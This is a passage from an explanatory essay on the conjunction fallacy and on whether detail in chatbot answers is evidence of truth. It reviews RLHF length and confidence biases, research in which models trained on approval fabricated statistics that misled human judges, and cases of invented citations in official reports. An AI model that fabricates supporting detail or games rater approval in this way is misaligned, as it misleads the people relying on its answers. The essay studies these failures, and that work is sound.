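Miscounting pulls estimates toward 0.5. If d is 0.1, an event with a true probability of 0.10 gets an average estimate of 0.18, and a narrower event with a true probability of 0.08 gets 0.16. Individual estimates vary around these averages, enough that someone who draws on 100 remembered days will give the narrower event the higher estimate roughly a third of the time.

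The model predicts that the fallacy will be most common when the detailed event is nearly as probable as the general one, which is what earlier experiments had found. It also makes a less obvious prediction. Probability theory requires that

$$P(A) + P(B) = P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B)$$

Miscounting distorts all four estimates, but the distortions on the two sides should cancel on average. Costello and Watts tested this by asking 83 people to estimate how often Irish weather was, for example, cloudy, cold, "cloudy and cold" and "cloudy or cold". The conjunction fallacy appeared in 49% of the answers, yet the two sides differed by an average of only 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

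A second experiment with 66 people gave less clear results. The average difference was −3.90 for this equation and 3.82 for another that should also balance. Costello and Watts emphasize the combined average of −0.01, but two averages that differ from zero in opposite directions are weaker evidence than two averages near zero.

Other results from that experiment fit better. Costello and Watts constructed four sums that should leave one d, and these averaged between 22.5 and 26.5. Two more sums that should leave 2d averaged 48.7 and 52.7. People whose answers were noisier by this measure also committed the fallacy more often, with a correlation of 0.57.

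A rule of thumb can also make the equation balance, though Costello and Watts first argued that none could. Their paper *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (2016) acknowledges that a rival model by Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues does so. In that model, people take a weighted average of the two parts' probabilities, leaning toward the lower one for "and" and the higher one for "or". If the parts have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 and the favored part gets a weight of 0.7, "and" comes to 0.38 and "or" to 0.62. These add up to 1, as the parts do, even though the correct probability for "and" can't exceed 0.2. People can therefore satisfy the equation on average while using the wrong rule. The 2016 paper also reports smaller variations in the sums that Costello and Watts think only their own model predicts.

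The original noise model cannot explain fallacy rates above 50%, such as the 85% or more found for Linda, because the detailed event's average estimate is never higher than the general one's. The 2016 paper therefore assumes that people miscount combinations slightly more often than single events. Suppose the general event has a true probability of 0.05 and an error rate of 0.05, while the detailed event has a true probability of 0.045 and an error rate of 0.065. The average estimates are then 0.095 and 0.104, so the detailed event gets the higher estimate more than half the time. This version can also explain why a group judging only the detailed event might give a higher average estimate than a group judging only the general one.

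Some independent evidence supports the extra error. In two experiments by Zhao and colleagues, people looked at sets of colored shapes and estimated what share were, for example, red or red squares. Their estimates for combinations varied more and were further from the truth than their estimates for single features. The extended model also reproduced 29 fallacy rates from an experiment by Fisk and Pidgeon, with a correlation of 0.95. But for each of the 29 combinations, the simulation used whichever probability fit best, within limits, and Costello and Watts call the result a match, not a prediction. The largest miss was on the highest rate, 83.9%, for which the simulation gave 65.7%.

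The Istanbul forecasts are harder to fit. With an error rate of 5%, the average estimate for even the rarest event would be about 5%, but both groups' averages were below 0.5%. Those were geometric means, which are usually lower than ordinary averages, so the comparison is rough.

Even if the noise model is right, it gives readers little reason to trust detailed stories. Noise inflates estimates of improbable things, and each added condition makes a story less probable. In the earlier six-step scenario, an error rate of 0.05 would lower the average estimate for the first step from 0.80 to 0.77 and raise the estimate for the whole story from 0.26 to 0.29. A story with a true probability of 0.01 would get an average estimate of 0.059, nearly six times the true probability. Under the model, people aren't using the wrong rule, but they still believe such stories more than they should.

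Defenders of the original interpretation also stress that the error is widespread. *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* reviews more than three decades of experiments and argues that the fallacy is robust, can affect experts as much as laypeople, and may matter in real life.

### Support and informativeness

In 2008 Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori proposed that people may be reporting *evidential support*, or how far the evidence raises or lowers a claim's probability, rather than the probability itself. In an invented version of the Linda case, her description lowers the probability that she is a bank teller from 2% to 1% and raises the probability that she is a feminist bank teller from 0.4% to 0.8%. A participant who ranks the second claim higher has noticed something true about the evidence, but the second claim is still less probable than the first. A claim can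 gain a lot of support and remain improbable if it started out improbable enough.

Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, object that people commit the fallacy even when nobody has given them any evidence. They cite an experiment by Yates and Carlson with two unrelated predictions: that Michigan's governor would succeed in raising the state income tax, and that Bo Derek would win an Academy Award. The fallacy rate was 56%. The students who judged the California earthquake and flood more probable than a flood anywhere in North America were given no evidence either.

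Dorst and Mandelkern's own explanation is that people are ranking guesses. They imagine a student called Latif, who has offers from four law schools. In recent years, 38% of applicants with the same choice went to Yale, 30% to Harvard, 20% to Stanford and 12% to New York University. "Yale" is a natural guess about where Latif will go, even though it is probably wrong. "Not Yale" is more likely to be right but sounds odd as an answer, and "one of those four" is certain to be right but tells us nothing. A good guess, they argue, balances the chance of being right against how much it rules out:

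$$\text{value of a guess} = P(\text{guess}) \times J^{\,q}$$

Here q is the share of possible answers that the guess rules out, and J, which is at least 1, measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. "Yale" rules out three of the four schools, so its q is 0.75. "Yale or Harvard" rules out two, so its q is 0.5. When J is 5, "Yale or Harvard" is the better guess, with a value of 1.52 against 1.27 for "Yale". When J is 12, "Yale" is better, with a value of 2.45 against 2.36.

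The Linda case also has four possibilities, since she may or may not be a bank teller and may or may not be a feminist. "Feminist bank teller" rules out three of them, while "bank teller" rules out only two. If 80% of bank tellers like Linda are feminists, "feminist bank teller" is a better guess than "bank teller" whenever J is above 2.44, even though it is less probable.

The guessing theory predicts that the fallacy will become more common as the added detail becomes more likely. Tentori and Crupi told people about Mark, who held some of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets Mark held, the more people ranked "Mark is a scientist and will win the lottery" above "Mark is a scientist". The noise model predicts the same pattern, so the result doesn't support one over the other.

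Tversky and Kahneman considered this kind of trade-off but doubted that people asked to rank statements by probability would think they were being asked to rank them by informational value. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people weigh guesses whenever they talk about uncertain things, and that everyday questions such as "What's most likely?" usually invite a guess. Others accept the general idea but not the formula. Skipper, in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs*, argues that it fails some plausible requirements for good guesses and offers a different one. Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, note that analyzing guesses as a trade-off between accuracy and specificity has recently become popular.

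The comparisons between separate groups are hard to explain with this theory too. Dorst and Mandelkern apply it to the flood problem, arguing that the earthquake version is more informative and only somewhat less probable. But they say that questions about frequency weaken the fallacy because any number is an equally informative answer to "how many?". The students in the flood experiment and the forecasters in Istanbul also answered with numbers, so by the same reasoning, asking for a percentage should have weakened the effect in both cases.

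If the theory is right, many people who ranked the detailed statement higher gave a reasonable answer to the question they thought they were answering. An informative guess is also useful, since someone who guesses that Latif will choose Yale can start looking at apartments in New Haven. But Dorst and Mandelkern accept that people are bad at conscious reasoning about probability and sometimes bet on the less likely option. A reader may prefer a chatbot's detailed forecast because it would be more useful if true, but that usefulness isn't evidence that the forecast is true.

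### Detail as a sign of a good source

So far the defenders have offered reasons why people might *rank* a detailed claim higher. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann developed an argument that could justify *believing* such a claim more. What a source says is evidence about how reliable it is, and a reader who comes to trust the source more should also be more confident in its claims.

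Take an invented case. A source is equally likely to be an expert or a bluffer. Experts' general claims are right 90% of the time and bluffers' 50%. Experts give details 80% of the time and bluffers 40%. Once we know which kind of source we have, the presence of detail makes no further difference to the accuracy of the general claim. Among 100 such sources we would expect:

| Source | Gave details | Of these, general claim right | Gave no details | Of these, general claim right |
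|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 experts | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 bluffers | 20 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| All 100 | 60 | 46 | 40 | 24 |

Before seeing whether the source gives details, a reader should have a credence of 0.70 in the general claim, because 70 of the 100 claims are right. Details raise the probability that the source is an expert from 1/2 to 2/3, since 40 of the 60 sources that gave them are experts. The credence in the general claim then rises to

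$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 \approx 0.77$$

If the source could have given details and didn't, the credence should fall to 0.60. Details raise it only modestly, from 0.70 to 0.77, even though experts give them twice as often as bluffers. Even details that proved the source was an expert could not raise the credence above 0.90, because experts are wrong 10% of the time.

The details themselves can also be wrong. Suppose that among the sources whose general claim is right, 35 of the 36 experts and 5 of the 10 bluffers also get every detail right. The full detailed claim then holds in 40 of 60 cases, so its probability is about 0.67. That is lower than the 0.77 the same reader should give the general claim, but higher than the 0.60 a reader should give the general claim when the source gives no details. A reader who sees the details can therefore reasonably give the full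 detailed claim more credence than a reader who sees no details gives the general claim.

This makes the argument the most direct defense of the results from separate groups. The forecasters who read about an invasion of Poland could in principle have taken it as a sign that somebody knowledgeable thought one likely, but they were reading a question from researchers, and nobody had claimed that the invasion would happen. The statements about Linda were not testimony either. When Jarvstad and Hahn tested Bovens and Hartmann's model in 2011, they found little evidence that it explained people's answers to standard conjunction problems.

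But people can sometimes judge a source from what it produces. In *A Computational Theory of Subjective Probability* (2014), Maguire, Moser and colleagues bought two lottery tickets with randomly chosen numbers. They mixed each ticket's numbers with four other sets they had generated to be more regular, and asked 130 students to pick out the real ticket. The students, who did not know where the other sets came from, were right 64% of the time for one ticket and 66% for the other, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

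Maguire and colleagues also argue that a combination of outcomes can be more "subjectively probable" than either part. They define subjective probability by how much a person would have to revise their picture of the world to accommodate an outcome, so their result does not contradict the conjunction rule. The lottery task was also easy, because the regularities were visible in the numbers. Someone reading a detailed answer about an unfamiliar subject often can't tell an expert's details from a bluffer's, and has to rely on how often experts and bluffers each give details. If bluffers could invent details effortlessly and gave them as often as experts, the credence in the general claim should stay at 0.70.

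## The view that AI training makes detail a poor sign of truth

Details from a witness are good evidence partly because they are hard to fake. Someone who invents the color of a car or the name of a street must keep the details consistent under questioning and risk being caught if one proves false, so people who don't know often stay vague. A language model builds text by repeatedly picking a likely next word, and an exact date is no harder for it to produce than "some years ago". Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, note that training a model to do this rewards coherence and plausibility over factual accuracy.

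In the earlier example, details raised a reader's credence from 0.70 to 0.77 because experts gave them twice as often as bluffers. If bluffers also give details 80% of the time, 36 of the 40 experts who give them have the general claim right, and so do 20 of the 40 bluffers. The reader's credence should be

$$\frac{36 + 20}{40 + 40} = 0.70$$

which is what it was before the reader saw any details. Some of the details may be true, but their presence no longer helps to tell experts from bluffers.

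A single model can be well informed about one question and guessing at the next. Its details are a good sign of truth only if it gives fewer of them when it is guessing. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) offers indirect evidence from five models, which were asked factual questions both in full and with the thing asked about left out. The models answered 98.3% of the full questions, and 39.1% of those answers were wrong. They sometimes held back on the incomplete questions, answering only about two-thirds of them, but 52.0% of those answers were wrong. The experiment measured only whether the models answered, and a model that does answer may still give less detail when it is guessing.

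### How ratings can reward the look of thoroughness

Developers commonly train chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, r. Finally, they adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. A standard formula links the scores to the choices:

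$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose raters see two equally accurate answers, one brief and one with extra names, dates and steps, and 60% prefer the fuller one. The reward model must score the fuller answer about 0.41 higher to match their choices.

The last step can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. Developers usually penalize the chatbot for drifting too far from its original behavior, and a number called β sets the strength of that penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the formula for the best trade-off between score and penalty, in which each answer's original probability grows in proportion to

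$$e^{\,r/\beta}$$

If β is 0.1 and the chatbot originally wrote the two answers equally often, it will now write the fuller one about 58 times as often as the brief one. Real training may stop well short of this ratio, but it pushes in the same direction. This can happen even if the raters are careful, because they can see at a glance that an answer looks thorough but may need hours to find out whether it is right.

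### Length bias in ratings and reward models

Human raters slightly prefer longer answers. In *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the answers people chose were slightly longer on average than the ones they rejected. Formatting can matter more. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set. People chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none.

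To see what models learn from such data, the same researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon. The models they tested preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs and the version with a list in 89.5%. Across the five features studied, a reward model tended to favor answers with more of a feature (average correlation +0.36), while human judges mildly disliked them (−0.12).

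One of the five features was vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. Reward models favored the vague versions far more than people did, and their choices differed from the human majority's in over half of the pairs. This fits poorly with the view that training rewards detail as such. These reward models seem to have favored answers that appear comprehensive, and such answers may contain few exact dates or figures.

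That appearance could do harm when doctors and patients ask questions. In comparisons of answers to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers were systematically longer and tended to score worse on safety. Longer case descriptions also led to many more accuracy failures, yet the models rarely declined to answer or referred the case to someone else.

Some developers have overcorrected for length bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer and a correct one. The correct answer was either concise, averaging 171 words, or padded, averaging 477. An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often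 when it was padded, sometimes preferring a concise wrong answer.

All five reward models also scored wrong answers higher when they were stated flatly than when they began with an admission of doubt. When the correct answer contained the admission, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores rewards a chatbot for sounding sure, whether its answers are long or short.

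Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small chatbot with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter but more confident, and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change and RLHF alone did not. The researchers also reviewed 30 published attempts to remove biases of this kind, and none had enough evidence to show that the bias was gone rather than moved elsewhere. Short answers from a newer model are therefore not necessarily more honest.

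### More convincing without being more correct

Rewarding models for looking thorough matters more if it changes what people believe. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are now several generations old. In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose one of two answers and argued for its choice. People then had three minutes, with the story in front of them, to decide which answer was right. In another task, the model wrote a program and people had ten minutes to judge whether it worked.

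After RLHF, people approved more of the models' outputs, but the outputs were correct hardly more often than before. The researchers tried two reward models for the story task, one trained specifically to judge the arguments in that task and one trained on general chatbot ratings.

| Task and reward model | Rise in human approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
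|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Detail seems to have contributed through invented evidence. Models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but before RLHF it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. In one case, a trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated. The person judging it wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

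These results became a standard citation for the claim that RLHF teaches models to mislead. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). The reward models for the story task did not receive the story, so they could not tell a true argument from a false one. The chatbot received only the story's opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

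The critics reran the story task with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer chatbot. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had not improved in the original setup. They did not repeat the tests with human judges or retrain the programming model, though they found that about a third of the programming problems had also been cut short. They have therefore shown that the original experiment is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, but not that people would have judged the corrected model's answers accurately.

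Wen's team told the critics that they limited the information deliberately, because human raters often lack the full facts too. The critics replied that the paper never mentions this. Both sides accept that optimizing for approval can reward misleading answers, but they disagree about how often normal training does so. The evidence so far suggests that this depends largely on whether the scorer can check the answer. Someone rating two forecasts about the next decade can't check them, much as a reward model that hasn't seen the story can't check answers about it.

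*Machine Bullshit* (2025) offers evidence against RLHF that does not depend on that experiment. It uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as statements made without regard to whether they are true. It tested AI assistants in 2,400 scenarios, alongside datasets on marketplaces and politics, and found that RLHF made models significantly more indifferent to truth. The forms of bullshit it looked for include unverified claims, "paltering" (using true statements to mislead), weasel words and empty rhetoric. The last two are vague, so a model can be indifferent to truth without being specific.

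### Citations that lead nowhere

A citation is an especially persuasive kind of supporting detail because it suggests that somebody found and read a source. But a language model can write an author, title and volume number for a source that does not exist.

The consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on business uses of AI after the research group GPTZero found AI-generated errors and false claims in its case studies. The Financial Times broke the story, according to *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026). Case studies, like citations, are persuasive because readers assume that somebody looked into the facts.

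In *Invisible Trust Markers*, McIntosh (2026) relays several government cases collected by Rachel George for Tech Policy Press, including a White House health report that cited nonexistent studies and a draft of South Africa's AI policy that contained six fabricated citations. McIntosh argues that readers trust a document's format and assume that someone checked its contents. In her example from before chatbots, a Harvard medical professor laid out an opinion piece on COVID restrictions like a journal article and posted it on LinkedIn, and the news channel CNBC covered it as a paper. McIntosh notes that the professor had spent two decades learning to write in that format, while a chatbot can reproduce it in seconds.

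People can also act on a false report before anyone traces its source. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, and identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. American forces came close to boarding the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), which summarizes the CNN investigation and its four anonymous sources. An analyst had misidentified the cargo in a report prepared with the help of AI. It is unclear how much the AI tool and the analyst each contributed to the mistake, or whether a vaguer report would have caused less alarm.

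Such cases show that invented support can get past professionals, but not how often it does. More broadly, a 2025 study of AI assistants that Oliveira and colleagues cite found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Errors about sources were common.

### When detail could regain its value

Models have become more accurate since many of these experiments, and a reader should trust a more accurate model more. But accuracy alone doesn't make detail a useful sign of truth. If a model's general claims are right 95% of the time whether or not it adds details, the reader should be 95% confident in them either way.

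Checking can restore what cheap detail has lost. Return to the example in which experts and bluffers both give details 80% of the time, and suppose the details include a citation. When a reader looks it up, 95% of the experts' citations hold up and 50% of the bluffers' do. Of the 80 sources, 38 experts and 20 bluffers pass. If passing tells the reader nothing more than which kind of source this is likely to be, the credence in the general claim becomes

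$$\frac{38 \times 0.9 + 20 \times 0.5}{58} \approx 0.76$$

That is almost as high as the 0.77 that details alone justified when they were harder for bluffers to produce. The credence falls to about 0.54 if the citation fails the check and stays at 0.70 if nobody checks it.

Readers also seem to need outside checks to learn which sources to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the accurate chatbot far more than the inaccurate one (67% against 21%). Without that feedback, the consistently wrong chatbot persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%,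 and the researchers treat the two as equally persuasive.

A preference for fuller answers is not always a bias. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that thorough explanations with supporting evidence often deserve higher ratings than brief, vague ones, and that users sometimes ask for detail. Expert ratings can also track real quality. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers compare legal documents that a model had deliberately written at three levels of quality. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order about 67% of the time, compared with 54% for scores from a detailed checklist. Training on judgments like these could reward substance as well as appearance.

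To find out whether a model's details are a good sign of truth, researchers would need to measure how its accuracy varies with the amount of detail it gives unprompted. For example, a model might answer 200 questions about whether various factories will close, and include an exact date in 100 of the answers. If the general claim is right in 85 of the answers with dates and 60 of those without, a date is good evidence that the claim is right, even if many of the dates are wrong. If the figures are 73 and 72, a date is almost no evidence. The questions must leave the date optional, because a model that is asked for a date will give one whether or not its claim is well founded.

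Existing measurements don't quite test whether a model that volunteers a precise answer is more likely to be right about the general point. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) rewrote a model's answers to difficult factual questions in less and less precise forms, each covering more of the answers the model might have given. Accuracy generally rose as precision fell, as the conjunction rule would lead us to expect.

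Developers could also try to make an answer's precision reflect the evidence for it. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a system that words each claim as precisely as the available evidence supports. If it works, an exact date means that the system found evidence for that date. The paper warns that a weak system could use the same method to look trustworthy by being vague, so it recommends reporting both how much specific information the answers keep and how much of that information is supported.

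## Whether explanations help readers tell right answers from wrong ones

If detail is good evidence, a chatbot's explanation should raise readers' belief in right answers more than in wrong ones, whereas if detail only makes an answer sound better, the explanation should raise belief in both by about the same amount. Researchers can test this with exam and trivia questions because they know which answers are right. But an explanation usually makes an answer longer, gives reasons for it and makes it sound more certain, and each of these could affect readers differently.

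### What the model knows and what readers can tell

Steyvers and colleagues compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, answered multiple-choice exam questions on ten subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered short trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and its usual explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

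For the exam questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. For the trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability the model assigned to "true".

| Model and questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | AUC, model | AUC, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
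| GPT-3.5, exam | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2, exam | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

The last two columns are the most relevant to whether an explanation is evidence that an answer is right. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one about three times in four. Readers' confidence was higher for the right one only about six times in ten, not much better than guessing. In an announcement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers calls this difference between the model and readers the discrimination gap.

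The calibration gap was large for the two older models, mostly because readers were overconfident, and small for GPT-4o. Some of the overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that covered the whole range of the model's confidence, so participants saw more hard ones than an ordinary user would. GPT-4o got 85% of a sample of 5,000 trivia questions right, but only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions is a less convincing explanation for the discrimination gap, because the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did on the same questions.

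Steyvers and his coauthors guess that so little of the model's uncertainty reaches readers because, once a model has written an answer, the most likely text to follow is text that supports it. That text may therefore sound as confident when the answer is shaky as when it is solid.

Most participants also knew too little to catch mistakes. On the exam questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers in it.

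Everyone in this experiment saw an explanation, so it can't tell us whether readers would have done better or worse without one.

### Length and tone

In a second experiment by Steyvers and his coauthors, with 179 people, longer explanations raised readers' confidence but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Every answer came with the phrase "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only the phrase. Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers assigned the phrases regardless of the model's confidence, so "I am sure" often came with a doubtful answer.

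In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for an ideal length for AI answers. They asked 24 people to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of which were wrong. Participants caught an estimated 54% of medium-length wrong answers (95% confidence interval 36% to 71%), 25% of short ones (13% to 42%) and 31% of long ones (17% to 49%). But these intervals overlap, and each length had only a few wrong answers. Neither experiment separated length from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a text.

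Tone had a clearer effect. Readers were more confident in an answer when the model wrote that it was sure than when it wrote that it was not. This is reasonable if a model's tone reflects how likely it is to be right, so Steyvers and his coauthors estimated what would happen if it did. They kept only the judgments they had already collected where the tone happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" for answers with a confidence of 0.65 or less, "sure" for those above 0.75, and "somewhat sure" for those in between.

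Readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. Their AUC rose to 0.694 for GPT-3.5, 0.652 for PaLM2 and 0.689 for GPT-4o. Their calibration error fell to 0.150, 0.225 and 0.111 respectively, and the GPT-4o figure is lower than the model's own calibration error.

This was a simulation, since no participant saw only matched answers. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same data, which makes the improvement look larger than it would be with new readers. When they averaged over every pair of cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.649 and the calibration error 0.203, still better than with the usual explanations. In another experiment with 81 people, they had GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 rewrite their usual explanations to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The same matching gave AUCs of 0.678 and 0.689. Because the rewritten explanations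 largely kept the original arguments, most of the gain probably came from tone.

Matched wording helped participants tell which of the model's answers to doubt, but it did not help them answer the exam questions themselves, because they still didn't know the right answers.

A confident tone doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones if it doesn't reflect the model's confidence. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. Participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. They also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw the prediction alone, and others saw it with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations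 were similar in length, so length is unlikely to account for any differences in their effects.

Participants' accuracy was about the same in all four groups. They followed the model more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none. Persuasive wording did not increase their reliance on it further, and the effect seemed to fade when the wording became extreme. Much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions, although the researchers had not planned that analysis.

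These explanations were unlikely to be useful evidence, because the model wrote them from the same facts that participants could see, and a student's study time and absences can't prove that the student will pass. The explanations didn't help even though participants learned after every judgment whether they had been right.

### Reasons for right answers and for wrong ones

The best comparison of answers with and without explanations comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta, and half the answers were wrong. ChatGPT had written a one-paragraph explanation for each answer, right or wrong. Participants saw the answer alone,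 with the explanation, with three links to sources, or with both.

| What participants saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Participants who saw only the answer agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones because the questions were deliberately misleading. The researchers had kept only questions that more than half of a pilot group got wrong.

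In Kim and her coauthors' experiment, explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. The paper emphasizes that both went up, but the larger increase for right answers is what we would expect if explanations gave readers some evidence of whether an answer was right. However, the paper does not report the difference between the two increases as significant, and agreement with wrong answers had less room to rise because it started higher. The experiment by Palod and colleagues also suggests that explanations raise agreement more for right answers, but its groups were small.

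Participants' other ratings suggest they could hardly tell good explanations from bad ones. On a seven-point scale of how well an explanation justified its answer, they gave explanations of right answers an average of 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers 5.51. Explanations also reduced the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question, from 71% to 28% for right answers and from 65% to 28% for wrong ones. The explanations of wrong answers came from asking ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so they may be more polished than those a model gives when it makes a mistake unprompted, although the researchers found them similar to ChatGPT's ordinary answers.

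Explanations can make readers' judgments worse when readers already know the subject. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this with common-sense questions in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025). One question asked where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the best answer was "bedroom". For each of 100 questions, they had GPT-4o write one argument for the best answer and one for a poor answer. People rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely).

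| Question set | Answer | Rating without an argument | Rating with an argument in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations | Best | 4.10 | 3.84 |
| Social situations | Poor | 2.34 | 2.81 |
| General knowledge | Best | 4.35 | 3.91 |
| General knowledge | Poor | 2.41 | 2.86 |

The arguments made poor answers seem more likely and the best answers less likely. The gap between their ratings shrank from 1.76 points to 1.03 for social situations and from 1.94 to 1.05 for general knowledge. An argument's word count had almost no relation to how far it moved the ratings, so length does not explain this.

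The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation. They described circumstances in which the answer would be true, as if one argued that a dropped glass will bounce because it might land on a trampoline. A glass is less likely to land on a trampoline and bounce than to bounce at all, so a reader who finds bouncing more believable after hearing about the trampoline may be making the same mistake as the people who judged Linda. The reader could also have overlooked a real possibility, but few people would overlook much on a question as familiar as where to listen to the radio.

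More surprisingly, arguments *for* an obvious answer made it less believable. Palta and colleagues suggest that readers expect others to say only what needs saying, so they take an argument that something obvious is "plausible" to mean that it is only plausible. The rating scale may have contributed, because its middle point was labeled "plausible". If the arguments prompted readers to choose that label, both high and low ratings would have moved toward the middle, as they did.

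### Sources, labels and contradictions

Sources, unlike explanations, helped participants in Kim's experiment tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10.0, and this difference was statistically significant. Participants agreed with wrong answers more often when they saw both an explanation and sources (76.9%) than when they saw sources alone (68.2%).

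Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the AI's answer was wrong, those who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no links. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were real and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that broken or irrelevant ones could make matters worse by making an answer look more trustworthy.

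Readers can also benefit from being told plainly how an answer was produced. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) studied systems that search for documents and write an answer from them. Participants compared two answers to the same question. The better one drew on relevant documents, while the other covered only part of the topic or came from the model's memory alone. After participants said which they trusted more, the researchers added accurate notes and asked again. A note might list the supporting passages or warn that an answer could not be traced to any source.

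Participants preferred the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without notes on how far to trust the answer, and in 165 with them. The paper calls these notes explanations, but they were always true, and the explanations a chatbot gives usually argue for its answer. Only 21 people took part, and six of them made 60% of the comparisons, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Participants' comments show why detail alone is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Specific examples often increased their trust whether or not the examples were factual, and some participants preferred the worse answer because it gave more practical advice. Others ignored the notes on sources when they thought the question was a matter of opinion.

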